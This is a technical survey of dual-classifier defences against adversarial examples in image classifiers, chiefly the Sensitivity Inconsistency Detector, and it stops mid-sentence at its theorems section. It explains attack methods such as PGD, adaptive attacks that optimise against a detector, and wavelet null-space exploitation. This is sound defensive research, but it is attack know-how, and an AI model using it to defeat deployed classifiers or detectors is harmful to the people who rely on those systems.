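# Dual-classifier defences against adversarial examples

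## Adversarial examples and the idea of a second classifier

A dual-classifier defence protects an image classifier against inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. It runs every input through the protected model, called the primary classifier (F), and a companion classifier (G). Designers want G to match F on ordinary images and differ from it on altered ones, so that disagreement is a sign of attack. The best-known design is the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), which Tian, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (2021).

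### How a classifier goes wrong

A network that sorts images into K classes produces K raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and truck, logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.0 become probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the label is "cat". Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If the picture does show a cat, the loss is about 0.09. If the probability on "cat" were only 0.07, the loss would be about 2.7.

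Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an input natural if its origin is benign. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a natural one but receives a different label. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual measures of closeness: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum distance allowed. A typical budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which allows every colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

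Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a linear score, a weighted sum of the n input values. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if m is 0.1 and ε is 8/255, each value contributes about 0.003 and the total shift is nearly 10. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so F's own confidence is a poor way to detect an attack.

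### Finding an adversarial example

Attackers use the same tool that trains the network. Training holds the images fixed and follows the gradient of the loss to better weights; an attack holds the weights fixed and follows the gradient to a worse image. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the strongest attack of its kind. One step is

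xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xₜ), y)) )

where y is the correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Suppose a colour value starts at 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.031, the step is 0.010 and the gradient stays positive. After three steps the value is 0.530. A fourth would take it to 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

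Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The other attacks that recur in this literature are close relatives:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result to the budget after each.
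- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approximates the classifier by a linear one, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes, which yields a nearly minimal perturbation.
- C&W, from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty on the logits that persists until the target class leads.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four complementary attacks, two of them self-tuning forms of PGD, with no settings to adjust by hand.

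### What a defender can aim for, and against whom

Adversarial training aims to classify attacked images correctly by generating attacks against the current state of the model and training on them. Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried, a large advance that still left more than half the images misclassified. Detection methods such as SID only have to notice the attack and refuse the input, which is easier than working out the right label. Refusal causes little trouble for a login system that can take another photograph, but it is a serious problem for a car that has to act at once. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) combine the two aims in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* by placing a companion beside an adversarially trained F, so that F resists many attacks and a detector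 screens the ones that succeed.

How well any detector works depends on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker attacks F without accounting for the companion or the detector. An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and designs the attack to defeat all of it. Carlini and Wagner describe an attacker between these two, who knows the type of defence but lacks the trained detector, and so builds a copy to practise on.

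A detector that catches almost every attack by an oblivious attacker can fail completely against one who targets it directly. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector by Grosse and colleagues, which adds an extra class for adversarial examples and trains the network to recognise them. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an oblivious attacker. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm on the defended network, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

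The reason is that the two tests sample different images. Many images within the budget fool F. An oblivious attack finds one using only F's loss, and this procedure leaves regularities that a detector can learn. An adaptive attacker also optimises against the detector's score, for instance by minimising L(F(x′), t) + λ·D(x′), where t is the target label, D(x′) is higher for more suspicious inputs, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient steps that change the label then also remove the regularities. A good result against oblivious attacks therefore shows only that the detector recognises the images one procedure produces. A secure defence must prevent an attacker from finding any image within the budget that both fools F and passes the detector, and published detectors have seldom met that standard. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) broke SID and three other detectors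 in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

### Transfer, and why a second opinion may be worthless

An attacker who does not know about the second classifier can still fool it by accident, because an image made to fool one model often fools another that the attacker never used. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) studied this effect, called transferability, across different machine-learning techniques and used it to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

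Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offer a geometric explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They measured how far an image must move before a model's label changes, and how far apart two models' boundaries lie along the same line. For neural networks on MNIST, the first model's boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction and the second model's boundary was 0.32 away from it, so an attack of size 5 goes past both.

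This is the central difficulty for a dual-classifier defence. If F and G learn from the same data in the same way, an attack that moves F from "cat" to "dog" tends to move G too, so their disagreement stays small and the attack goes undetected. Han and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, using images that PGD had altered so that VGG19, a convolutional network, labelled them "airplane". ResNet34, another convolutional network with ordinary training, also gave "airplane" a high probability, but a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, gave it a low one.

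Several kinds of similarity between models seem to affect how well adversarial examples transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and data mattered more for another. Robust training can also make models similar in this way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD transferred well among adversarially trained classifiers but only weakly between robust and ordinary ones. Internal structure also appears to matter. In experiments on pairs of models, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found a transfer rate of 98% when the models arranged their features alike and 5% when the arrangements were unrelated.

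Making G as different from F as possible is likely to cause more false alarms on natural images. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of models with increasingly different training methods and found that exactly one model of the pair was correct on a growing share of images. Averaging many models can take advantage of such images, but in a dual-classifier defence F and G disagree on them, so each is a likely false alarm. G has to share F's successes, and preferably its mistakes on natural images, without sharing its mistakes under attack. This is possible in principle, because transfer is a strong tendency but not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

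### The general scheme in numbers

The defence sends each input to F and G. A formula compares their outputs and produces a disagreement score, which a detector, D, uses to classify the input as "natural" or "attacked". If the input is classified as natural, the system returns F's label; otherwise it rejects the input.

Here are invented outputs for a natural picture of a cat and for an altered copy that an oblivious attacker has made to fool F:

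| Input | Output | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | F | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Natural | G | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Natural | F − G | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Attacked | F | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Attacked | G | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Attacked | F − G | −0.63 | 0.65 | −0.02 |

A simple disagreement score adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. It is 0.06 for the natural picture and 1.30 for the attacked one, so a detector with a threshold of 0.40 accepts the first and rejects the second. SID instead feeds the whole row of differences to a small network. Han and colleagues prefer one minus the probability that G gives to F's chosen label, which is 0.12 for the natural picture and 0.75 for the attacked one.

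The scheme can work even when G is wrong, as long as G's output changes differently from F's. G classifies cats and dogs, and the system looks for tampering by comparing the two classifiers' outputs, whereas the detector of Grosse and colleagues judges directly whether an input looks tampered with. An adaptive attacker can therefore try to bring G's output close to F's. If further changes within the budget bring G's outputs to 0.11, 0.85 and 0.04 while F's stay the same, the score falls to 0.10 and the system accepts the cat as a dog.

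### Measuring a detector

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that the detector wrongly flags. A common practice is to set the threshold so that 5% of natural images score above it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures detection without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random attacked input scores above a random natural one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

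The AUC can make a detector look better than it is, because it averages over all thresholds, including useless ones. Suppose that 90% of natural images score about 0.1, while the other 10%, unusual images on which F and G differ even without an attack, score between 0.7 and 0.9. Half of the attacked images score 1.3 and half score 0.5. An attacked image at 1.3 outscores every natural image, and one at 0.5 outscores 90% of them, so the AUC is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% = 95%. But at a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.8, so the detector misses the half of the attacked images that score 0.5.

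Catching them requires a threshold below 0.5, which doubles the number of false alarms. Even a 5% false alarm rate is a heavy burden when attacks are rare. At that rate, among 100,000 images of which 100 are attacks, this detector would stop 50 attacks and reject 4,995 legitimate images. Real detectors can be much worse. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that detectors of the kind Grosse and colleagues proposed had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacks.

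Bryniarski and colleagues report the attacker's success rate at a fixed detection threshold. Their measure, SR@5, is the share of targeted attacks that make F output the attacker's chosen wrong label and also escape detection when the threshold gives a 5% false positive rate. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of attacks fool F and the detector catches none of those, or that all attacks fool F and the detector catches 6%. In the example above, SR@5 is 50% if every attack fools F as intended.

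Neither measure means much unless we know which attack it was measured against. With a normally trained F on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 98.54% against PGD aimed at F alone. When they aimed PGD at both F and G, with the same budget of 8/255, the AUC fell to 58.13%.

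## The min-max objective: agree on natural inputs, differ on attacked ones

SID's design starts from an optimisation problem. Tian and colleagues take F as given and look for the companion G that solves

min over G of [ max over x ∈ X of ‖F(x) − G(x)‖² ]
subject to ‖F(x̂) − G(x̂)‖² ≥ ξ for every x̂ ∈ X̂

X is the set of N natural images used to train F, and X̂ is a set of adversarial examples, one for each image in X. F(x) and G(x) are each a list of K outputs, one per class. The double bars stand for Euclidean length, so ‖F(x) − G(x)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. ξ (xi) is the smallest squared difference that the designer will accept on an attacked image. This report also uses δ for the largest squared difference on any natural image.

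In the invented cat example, the squared distance is 0.0014 for the natural picture and 0.82 for the attacked copy. If X and X̂ contained only these two pictures, G would have δ = 0.0014 and satisfy the constraint for any ξ up to 0.82.

Tian and colleagues motivate this problem geometrically. They want G's decision boundaries to match F's except in the strongly curved places where, they argue, adversarial examples gather. They compare outputs instead of boundaries because, they say, a boundary's shape correlates closely with the classifier's outputs on the training images. This substitution weakens the requirement, since the problem constrains G only at 2N particular images and leaves its behaviour everywhere else open.

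### Why the worst natural image counts

Most training minimises an average loss, but here an average would hide the images that cause false alarms. Suppose F and G have a squared difference of 0.1 on 990 natural images and of 8 on ten others. The average is 0.18, which looks like close agreement, yet a detector that flags anything above 7 would reject all ten. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) note in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that the maximum loss is never below the average, so bounding the maximum gives a stronger guarantee. In SID's problem, δ limits the difference between F and G on every image in X, so a detector with its threshold just above δ would raise no false alarms on that set.

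The drawback of using the maximum is that it is sensitive to odd images. A single corrupted photograph on which F gives strange outputs can determine δ by itself, and G must then match F on that photograph even if it matches less well on the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler warn that one outlier can make the solution meaningless, and *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) also criticises the maximum for giving too much weight to the worst example.

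A maximum is also hard to optimise. A random batch of images gives an unbiased estimate of the average's gradient, but it usually doesn't contain the worst image. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler therefore keep a weight on each training example, raise it when the loss there is high, and draw examples half the time by weight and half the time uniformly. This makes the maximum workable, but it is stricter than most detectors need. An operator who accepts a 5% false positive rate can ignore the 5% of natural images where the difference is largest.

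### What the constraint buys

Without the constraint, the best G would be a copy of F, which gives δ = 0 but cannot detect anything. The constraint requires every adversarial example in X̂ to have a squared difference of at least ξ. If ξ is larger than δ, a threshold between them separates natural images from adversarial examples. Tian and colleagues picture this as a sphere, with the vectors F(x) − G(x) inside it for natural images and outside it for adversarial examples.

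They present the separation as a consequence of solving the problem, but it also requires ξ to exceed δ, which the problem does not ensure. A designer who sets ξ = 5 and finds a G with δ = 6 has met the constraint, but natural and attacked images may still have the same score.

A large ξ also does not guarantee that F and G choose different labels. Tian and colleagues define the outputs as logits, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If each of G's ten logits exceeds F's by 0.85, the squared differences sum to 10 × 0.85², or about 7.2, while the two classifiers agree on the label and on every probability. A detector that reads logits would still register the difference.

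### The missing attacker

Adversarial training is also a min-max problem, and the resemblance can mislead. Mądry and colleagues choose the parameters θ of a single classifier to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(F(x + r), y) ]

where E is an average over natural images x with correct labels y, and r is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's move: the most damaging r within the budget, which changes whenever θ does. If the worst-case loss is small enough on an image, no allowed change to that image fools the classifier, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

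SID takes its maximum over natural images. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler show that a maximum over data is also a game against an opponent, but this opponent can only choose an image in X, not alter it. The attacked images appear in the constraint as a fixed list. Tian and colleagues define each x̂ by the smallest change that alters F's label, without reference to G. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) write adversarial training as a maximum over both images and perturbations.

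The fixed list matters because it lets the defender move last. Suppose there are two attacks, A and B, and two possible companions, one that exposes only A and one that exposes only B. Whichever side chooses second wins, because the defender can pick the companion that exposes the attack, and the attacker can pick the attack that the companion misses. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) analyses adversarial examples as a game of this kind and states the general inequality that the defender never does better when the attacker moves last. In SID's problem, the defender picks G after the attacks are fixed, but in deployment G is in place first and the attacker can study it.

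Hamm and Mehra measured the effect of this order on a single MNIST classifier. FGSM with a budget of 0.1, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, produced an error rate of 44.6%. Retraining the classifier on those adversarial examples reduced its error on the same attack to 1.0%, but running FGSM again on the retrained classifier produced an error rate of 40.4%. A second round of retraining defended against the new attack but brought the error on the original one back up to 31.1%.

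For a companion, the equivalent failure is an image within the budget that fools F and is missing from X̂. The cat example ended with such an image: after the attacker's further changes, the squared distance between F's and G's probabilities was only 0.004. A G that satisfies SID's constraint perfectly can leave any number of these images available. To exclude them, the constraint would have to cover every image x′ that lies within ε of some natural x and that F labels differently from x:

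‖F(x′) − G(x′)‖² ≥ ξ for every such x′

This is a continuous region rather than a list, and the images in it that violate the condition change whenever G does, so training would have to search for new violations at every step. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) takes a similar approach, training a second model on attacks that target both it and the classifier. SID does not train on such attacks, which left it open to the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues.

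### Why SID does not solve the problem directly

The obvious method is to turn the constraint into a penalty. One possible loss for G is

‖F(x) − G(x)‖² + λ · max(0, ξ − ‖F(x̂) − G(x̂)‖²)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty, which vanishes once x̂ meets the constraint. Tian and colleagues reject the idea of building the constraint into the loss because it "easily causes overfitting".

The worry is reasonable because X and X̂ are finite and have no image in common, so a flexible enough G can copy F everywhere except in a tiny region around each x̂, where its output is very different. This G has δ = 0 and satisfies the constraint for any ξ, so it solves the problem as written. But it is useless as a defence, because a new adversarial example will almost certainly fall outside those regions, where both classifiers give identical outputs. The problem therefore needs some restriction on G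 that the formula leaves out.

The evidence that Tian and colleagues cite for overfitting is indirect. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 100% accuracy on attacked training images but 45.8% on attacked test images. Its accuracy on natural test images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Cai and colleagues suspect that adversarial training with strong attacks from the outset overfits to the attack in use. Both papers study a single classifier learning to give correct labels under attack, without a companion trained to disagree with it. Tian and colleagues report no trial of the penalty method, so the case against it is an argument by analogy.

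Both papers also treat overfitting as something to reduce. Cai and colleagues begin with weak attacks and strengthen them in stages. Raghunathan and colleagues find that the loss of accuracy on natural images shrinks as the training set grows. Training models directly to disagree may therefore be less hopeless than Tian and colleagues imply. Other defences do train models jointly to differ.

SID instead trains G separately, as an ordinary classifier on wavelet-transformed images. The different representation is supposed to make the two classifiers disagree on attacked inputs without using adversarial examples to train G. The min-max problem then plays no part in training and serves only as a standard for judging G afterwards.

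### The measurement on CIFAR-10

Tian and colleagues applied this standard to VGG on CIFAR-10. While G trained, they tracked the objective on 500 test images and the constraint on DeepFool versions of those images. They report that G approaches the optimal solution of the problem with ξ = 7.11 and that the objective falls to 5.95.

These values must be squared distances between logits, which fits the paper's definition of F(x). Probabilities would give a squared distance of at most 2, because the entries of a probability vector are never negative and their squares add up to at most 1. The distance reaches 2 only when F and G are each certain of a different class. If the squared distance is spread evenly over ten classes, 5.95 corresponds to a gap of 0.77 in each logit and 7.11 to a gap of 0.84.

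Taken literally, the two figures mean that all 500 natural images score at most 5.95 and all their attacked versions score at least 7.11, so a threshold of 6.5 would make no errors. But the margin of 1.16 is thin, and testing more images could narrow it but not widen it. The detector that Tian and colleagues later train for the same network and attack has an AUC slightly below 100%, even though it uses the whole vector of differences, which suggests that the gap does not hold in general.

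The claim that G is nearly optimal is harder to support. Any companion satisfies the constraint if the designer sets ξ afterwards to the smallest difference that the companion produces on attacked images. To establish optimality, Tian and colleagues would have to show that no other G with ξ = 7.11 can bring the objective much below 5.95, but the memorising G described above brings it to zero. The measurement does support the more modest conclusion that a companion trained without adversarial examples differed from F somewhat more on DeepFool images than on natural ones.

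### How steep the difference has to be

The objective also constrains the shape of F − G. This follows from Tian and colleagues' two conditions and the triangle inequality, though they do not derive it.

Let h(x) = F(x) − G(x), and suppose that x̂ lies within a distance η of the natural image x. The objective gives ‖h(x)‖ ≤ √δ, and the constraint gives ‖h(x̂)‖ ≥ √ξ. By the triangle inequality, h(x̂) can be no longer than h(x) plus the change between them. Rearranged, this gives

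‖h(x̂) − h(x)‖ ≥ ‖h(x̂)‖ − ‖h(x)‖ ≥ √ξ − √δ

Because x and x̂ are at most η apart, h must change at an average rate of at least (√ξ − √δ)/η between them, and at least that fast at some point. With the reported figures, √ξ is about 2.67 and √δ about 2.44, so h must change by at least 0.23. The distance is short; on two CIFAR-10 networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the length of DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% and 3.0% of the image's length.

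In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched within an L∞ distance of 0.031 (about 8/255) of each test image for the largest change in a network's outputs per unit of change in the input. The average was about 426 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 26 for an adversarially trained one. If h changes by 0.23 over a distance of 0.031, its rate of change is only about 7.

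The reported figures therefore require very little steepness, and ordinary networks can be many times steeper. However, 0.23 is a lower bound, because it compares the worst natural image with the least suspicious attacked one, and h may change far more between a typical pair. A more ambitious target raises this bound. With δ = 1 and ξ = 100, h would have to change by 9, at a rate of about 290 over the same distance.

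That steepness has to come from F or G, since h cannot change by more than the two of them combined. This creates a tension with robustness, because smoother classifiers have less room to disagree under attack. At the average rates Yang and colleagues measured, h could change by about 1.6 within the budget for two adversarially trained networks and by about 26 for two ordinary ones, though individual images will depart from these averages.

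F and G are differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient of ‖h(x′)‖² towards agreement. Where the difference h is steep, a small step can reduce ‖h‖ a lot. In the VGG measurement, the least suspicious attacked image would fall within the natural range if ‖h‖ dropped from 2.67 to 2.44, a reduction of less than a tenth. A wider gap between natural and attacked images would force the attacker to reduce ‖h‖ further, but it would also make h steeper, so each step could reduce ‖h‖ more.

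Steepness alone does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. The attacker could reduce the disagreement by moving back towards x, but F gives the correct label there. The attack needs a route that lowers ‖h‖ while F stays wrong, and the derivation does not prove that one exists. Such a route plausibly exists, because the attacker can adjust thousands of colour values and only has to avoid recrossing F's boundary.

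Hamm and Mehra push a single classifier in the opposite direction by penalising the size of the loss gradient, so that small changes to the input raise the loss less. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the highest error rate across their FGSM attacks was 2.5% with the penalty and 4.4% without it. However, a neural network they trained to generate attacks still caused an error rate of 49.8%. A similar penalty on the slope of h would make it harder for an attacker to erase SID's disagreement in small steps, but it would also limit how far √ξ can rise above √δ.

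## Building the companion with a wavelet transform

Tian and colleagues base SID's companion on the shape of F's decision boundary, the surface in image space where F's two leading logits are equal. They assume that attacks push images towards places where this surface bends sharply. A companion whose boundary differs from F's only in those places would classify attacked images differently from F but natural images the same way.

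Suppose inputs are points in a plane, and F labels those below its boundary "cat" and those above it "dog". The boundary is level at height 1, except for a narrow dip to height 0.2, and a natural cat input lies at height 0 beneath the dip. An attacker who raises this input by 0.3 moves it across the boundary, so F labels it "dog". If G's boundary stays level at height 1, G labels the input "cat" both before and after the attack, so F and G disagree only after it.

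### What the curvature measurements found

The premise comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, they located z, the boundary point nearest to each image. At z they measured how much the boundary bends in each direction v along the surface:

κ(z, v) = vᵀ ∇²f(z) v / ( ‖v‖² · ‖∇f(z)‖ )

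Here f is the difference between the two leading logits, ∇f is its gradient and ∇²f is its matrix of second derivatives. A flat surface has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has a curvature of size 1/R in every direction. Near natural images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Those few directions were largely the same from image to image, since the boundary near other images also curved along directions computed from 100 training images.

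In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, the preprint of that study, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) connected these directions to attacks. They measured how much of a DeepFool perturbation lies in the space spanned by the 200 leading shared directions. The part inside had 0.64 of the perturbation's length for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, compared with 0.25 for random noise and about 0.10 for the difference between two images. Squared lengths are a fairer measure of the shares because they add up. By that measure, 41% of the perturbation lies in the curved directions for LeNet and 36% for NiN, compared with 6.5% expected by chance. The perturbations are clearly concentrated in these directions, but more than half of their squared length lies elsewhere.

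These findings concern directions, whereas SID's premise concerns places on the boundary. The shortest path to a surface meets it at a right angle, so an attack along that path is perpendicular to every curved direction at the point where it reaches the boundary. The overlap Fawzi and colleagues found is with directions pooled across many images. They also measured the boundary only at points that attacks reach, so their results don't show whether it bends less elsewhere.

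In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on 50 CIFAR-10 test images. Mean curvature was higher at boundary points between an image and its adversarial version than at points between two natural images, which supports the premise. Other results in the paper are evidence against a narrow dip. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that fools an ordinary ResNet-50, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. At an L2 length of 0.5, perturbations along each of the first ten directions reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Between these directions, the distance to the boundary mostly changed smoothly, and they conclude that sharp protrusions do not cause adversarial examples. A companion therefore has to differ from F across a large region around each image, rather than at a few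 isolated bends. They also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, so the premise is less useful when F is already robust.

In the same paper, Paiton and colleagues question the formula behind the earlier measurements. Fawzi and colleagues restrict the second derivatives to the surface with the matrix I − ∇f∇fᵀ, which is correct only if the gradient has length 1. Paiton and colleagues tested a formula with this matrix on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where every curvature is 0.1, and the average error was about 150,000. When they rescaled the gradient first, the average error was 0.01, the error that one spurious zero among ten curvatures would produce. The problem therefore matters only if the original code followed the printed formula, and Paiton and colleagues say the earlier results may be correct for the cases studied.

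### Do the curved directions carry the class?

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) raise a more basic objection in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. They extracted curved directions by a similar method and tested how much a network relies on them. They projected images onto the most curved directions for each class, discarded everything else and classified what remained. A fairly small number of directions was often enough to determine the label, while the flattest directions contributed little. When they confined DeepFool to various subspaces, it needed only a small perturbation if the subspace contained directions the network uses to classify. In one example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer changed the label to "frog", and the same pattern pushed other images towards "frog" too.

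On this account, the network relies on the curved parts of the boundary to classify images. SID's premise is that a designer can reshape those parts without affecting natural images. If F relies on them to recognise cats, a companion that differs there may also disagree with F on ordinary cat images, which would raise false alarms. Jetley and colleagues similarly conclude that defences that suppress the directions in which the boundary curves gain robustness but lose accuracy.

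SID partly answers this objection because it leaves F unchanged. A photograph of a cat contains many cues, and a second network could reach the same label from a different mixture of them. Jetley and colleagues studied networks with fixed weights, so their results do not rule out a retrained companion, G, that agrees with F on natural images but relies on other directions. However, an accurate G must also be sensitive to some directions, and an attacker can use those. Jetley and colleagues' result also removes the reason to expect that the curved regions can be reshaped without reducing accuracy.

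### The construction

Tian and colleagues ask two things of the transform. It should be linear, in order to preserve the flat parts of the boundary, and it should reduce the dimension of the image, in order to distort the curved parts. For the second requirement they cite work on manifold learning, where squeezing data into fewer dimensions distorts its geometry. They build G as follows:

1. A wavelet transform splits each colour channel into four smaller images, called sub-bands. LL holds local averages, LH and HL hold changes in the vertical and horizontal directions, and HH holds diagonal detail.
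2. G adds the sub-bands with four trainable weights: Hx = w₁·LL + w₂·LH + w₃·HL + w₄·HH.
3. A network F̃, with F's architecture apart from the input size, classifies the result, so that G(x) = F̃(Hx).
4. Ordinary training on labelled natural images sets the four weights and the parameters of F̃, separately from F.

This training does not use F's outputs or involve the min-max problem, so G matches F on natural images only to the extent that both learn the same labels. Even when they do, their logits can differ.

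G's boundary is straight in every direction that H discards, because G gives the same outputs for any two images that differ only in a way that H removes. But the choice of wavelet and the four weights determine those directions, and training adjusts the weights for accuracy. The curvature premise may have inspired the design, but nothing in the procedure makes the two boundaries differ where F's is most curved.

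### One block of four pixels

The simplest wavelet, Haar, shows what the weighted sum keeps. It treats an image as separate 2×2 blocks. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the orthonormal version, which preserves squared length, gives

LL = (a + b + c + d)/2
LH = (a + b − c − d)/2
HL = (a − b + c − d)/2
HH = (a − b − c + d)/2

With all four weights equal to 1, b, c and d cancel and the sum is 2a. For instance, a block with a = 0.50, b = 0.52, c = 0.48 and d = 0.50 has sub-band values of 1.00, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.00, which add up to 1.00. G's input then depends on only one pixel in four. With weights (1, 0, 0, 0), the result is half the block's sum, so G's input is a blurred and shrunken copy of the image. Other weights combine the pixels differently but still give one number per block.

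The four sub-bands together contain all the information in the image, and information is lost only when they are added up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and Hx has 768, so H discards 2,304 dimensions regardless of the weights.

Tian and colleagues use a longer wavelet, sym17. Its filters span 34 pixels, so each output mixes a wide area and the separate blocks disappear. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so the size of the sub-bands depends on how the software treats the edges. If the software wraps the image around at its borders, each sub-band measures 16×16 and the count above still holds. If it pads the image and keeps every coefficient, a common default, each sub-band measures 32×32 and H does not reduce the dimension. The paper describes smaller sub-bands, and its theory depends on them.

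### Perturbations that never reach G

The discarded dimensions form the null space of H, the set of all perturbations r with Hr = 0. For any such r,

G(x + r) = F̃(Hx + Hr) = F̃(Hx) = G(x)

With the Haar wavelet and all weights equal to 1, an attacker can alter b, c and d in every block without changing G's outputs. With weights (1, 0, 0, 0), G's outputs also stay the same under any change that sums to zero within each block, such as adding 8/255 to two pixels and subtracting it from the other two.

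An oblivious attacker follows F's gradient, which generally has a component in the null space. That component helps fool F but has no effect on G, so it tends to create the disagreement that SID relies on. A random perturbation would have, on average, three quarters of its squared length in the null space, but real attacks are not random, and the component outside the null space may still be enough to fool G. This explanation of why SID can work does not depend on curvature.

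Jetley and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment. They computed DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet, an image classifier, on 2,000 pictures from the ImageNet collection. They then shrank each attacked picture from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged it again before classifying it. This resizing reduced accuracy on natural pictures only from 57.75% to 55.80%, but it cut the share of attacks that worked from 100% to 32.75%. Doubling the perturbations raised that share to 77.25%, and multiplying them by ten raised it to 97.65%, although their average length was still only about 2% of the pictures'. DeepFool was as effective as before when aimed at the network with the resizing included. SID retrains its second network, so the percentages need not carry over, but the experiment suggests that discarding dimensions protects best against minimal perturbations computed for another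 model.

A pure null-space attack does not help an adaptive attacker, because it changes F's output but leaves G's at the correct label. The attacker has to change G's output as well, and H does not prevent this. H is a fixed linear map once training ends, so the gradient of G's loss with respect to the image is Hᵀ times the gradient with respect to Hx. The attacker can then use the null space to adjust F's output without affecting G's.

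In the Haar example with equal weights, an attacker with an L∞ budget can change the a pixels by the full 8/255 to push G towards "dog". The attacker can also change the b, c and d pixels by up to 8/255 each to bring F's outputs towards G's without affecting G. With weights (1, 0, 0, 0), these two aims conflict, because moving G as far as possible means shifting all four pixels to the edge of the budget. The attack may fail within 8/255 in either case, but a transform that separates the inputs of F and G also lets an attacker control the two classifiers more independently.

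### The two theorems

Tian and colleagues support the construction with two theorems about simpler classifiers. Both assume that the inputs of each class k follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, and that the squared difference between F and G is at most δ on every natural input. Theorem 1 covers affine classifiers, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. It gives a lower bound on the chance that an attacked input x̂ produces a larger difference, for any t > 0:

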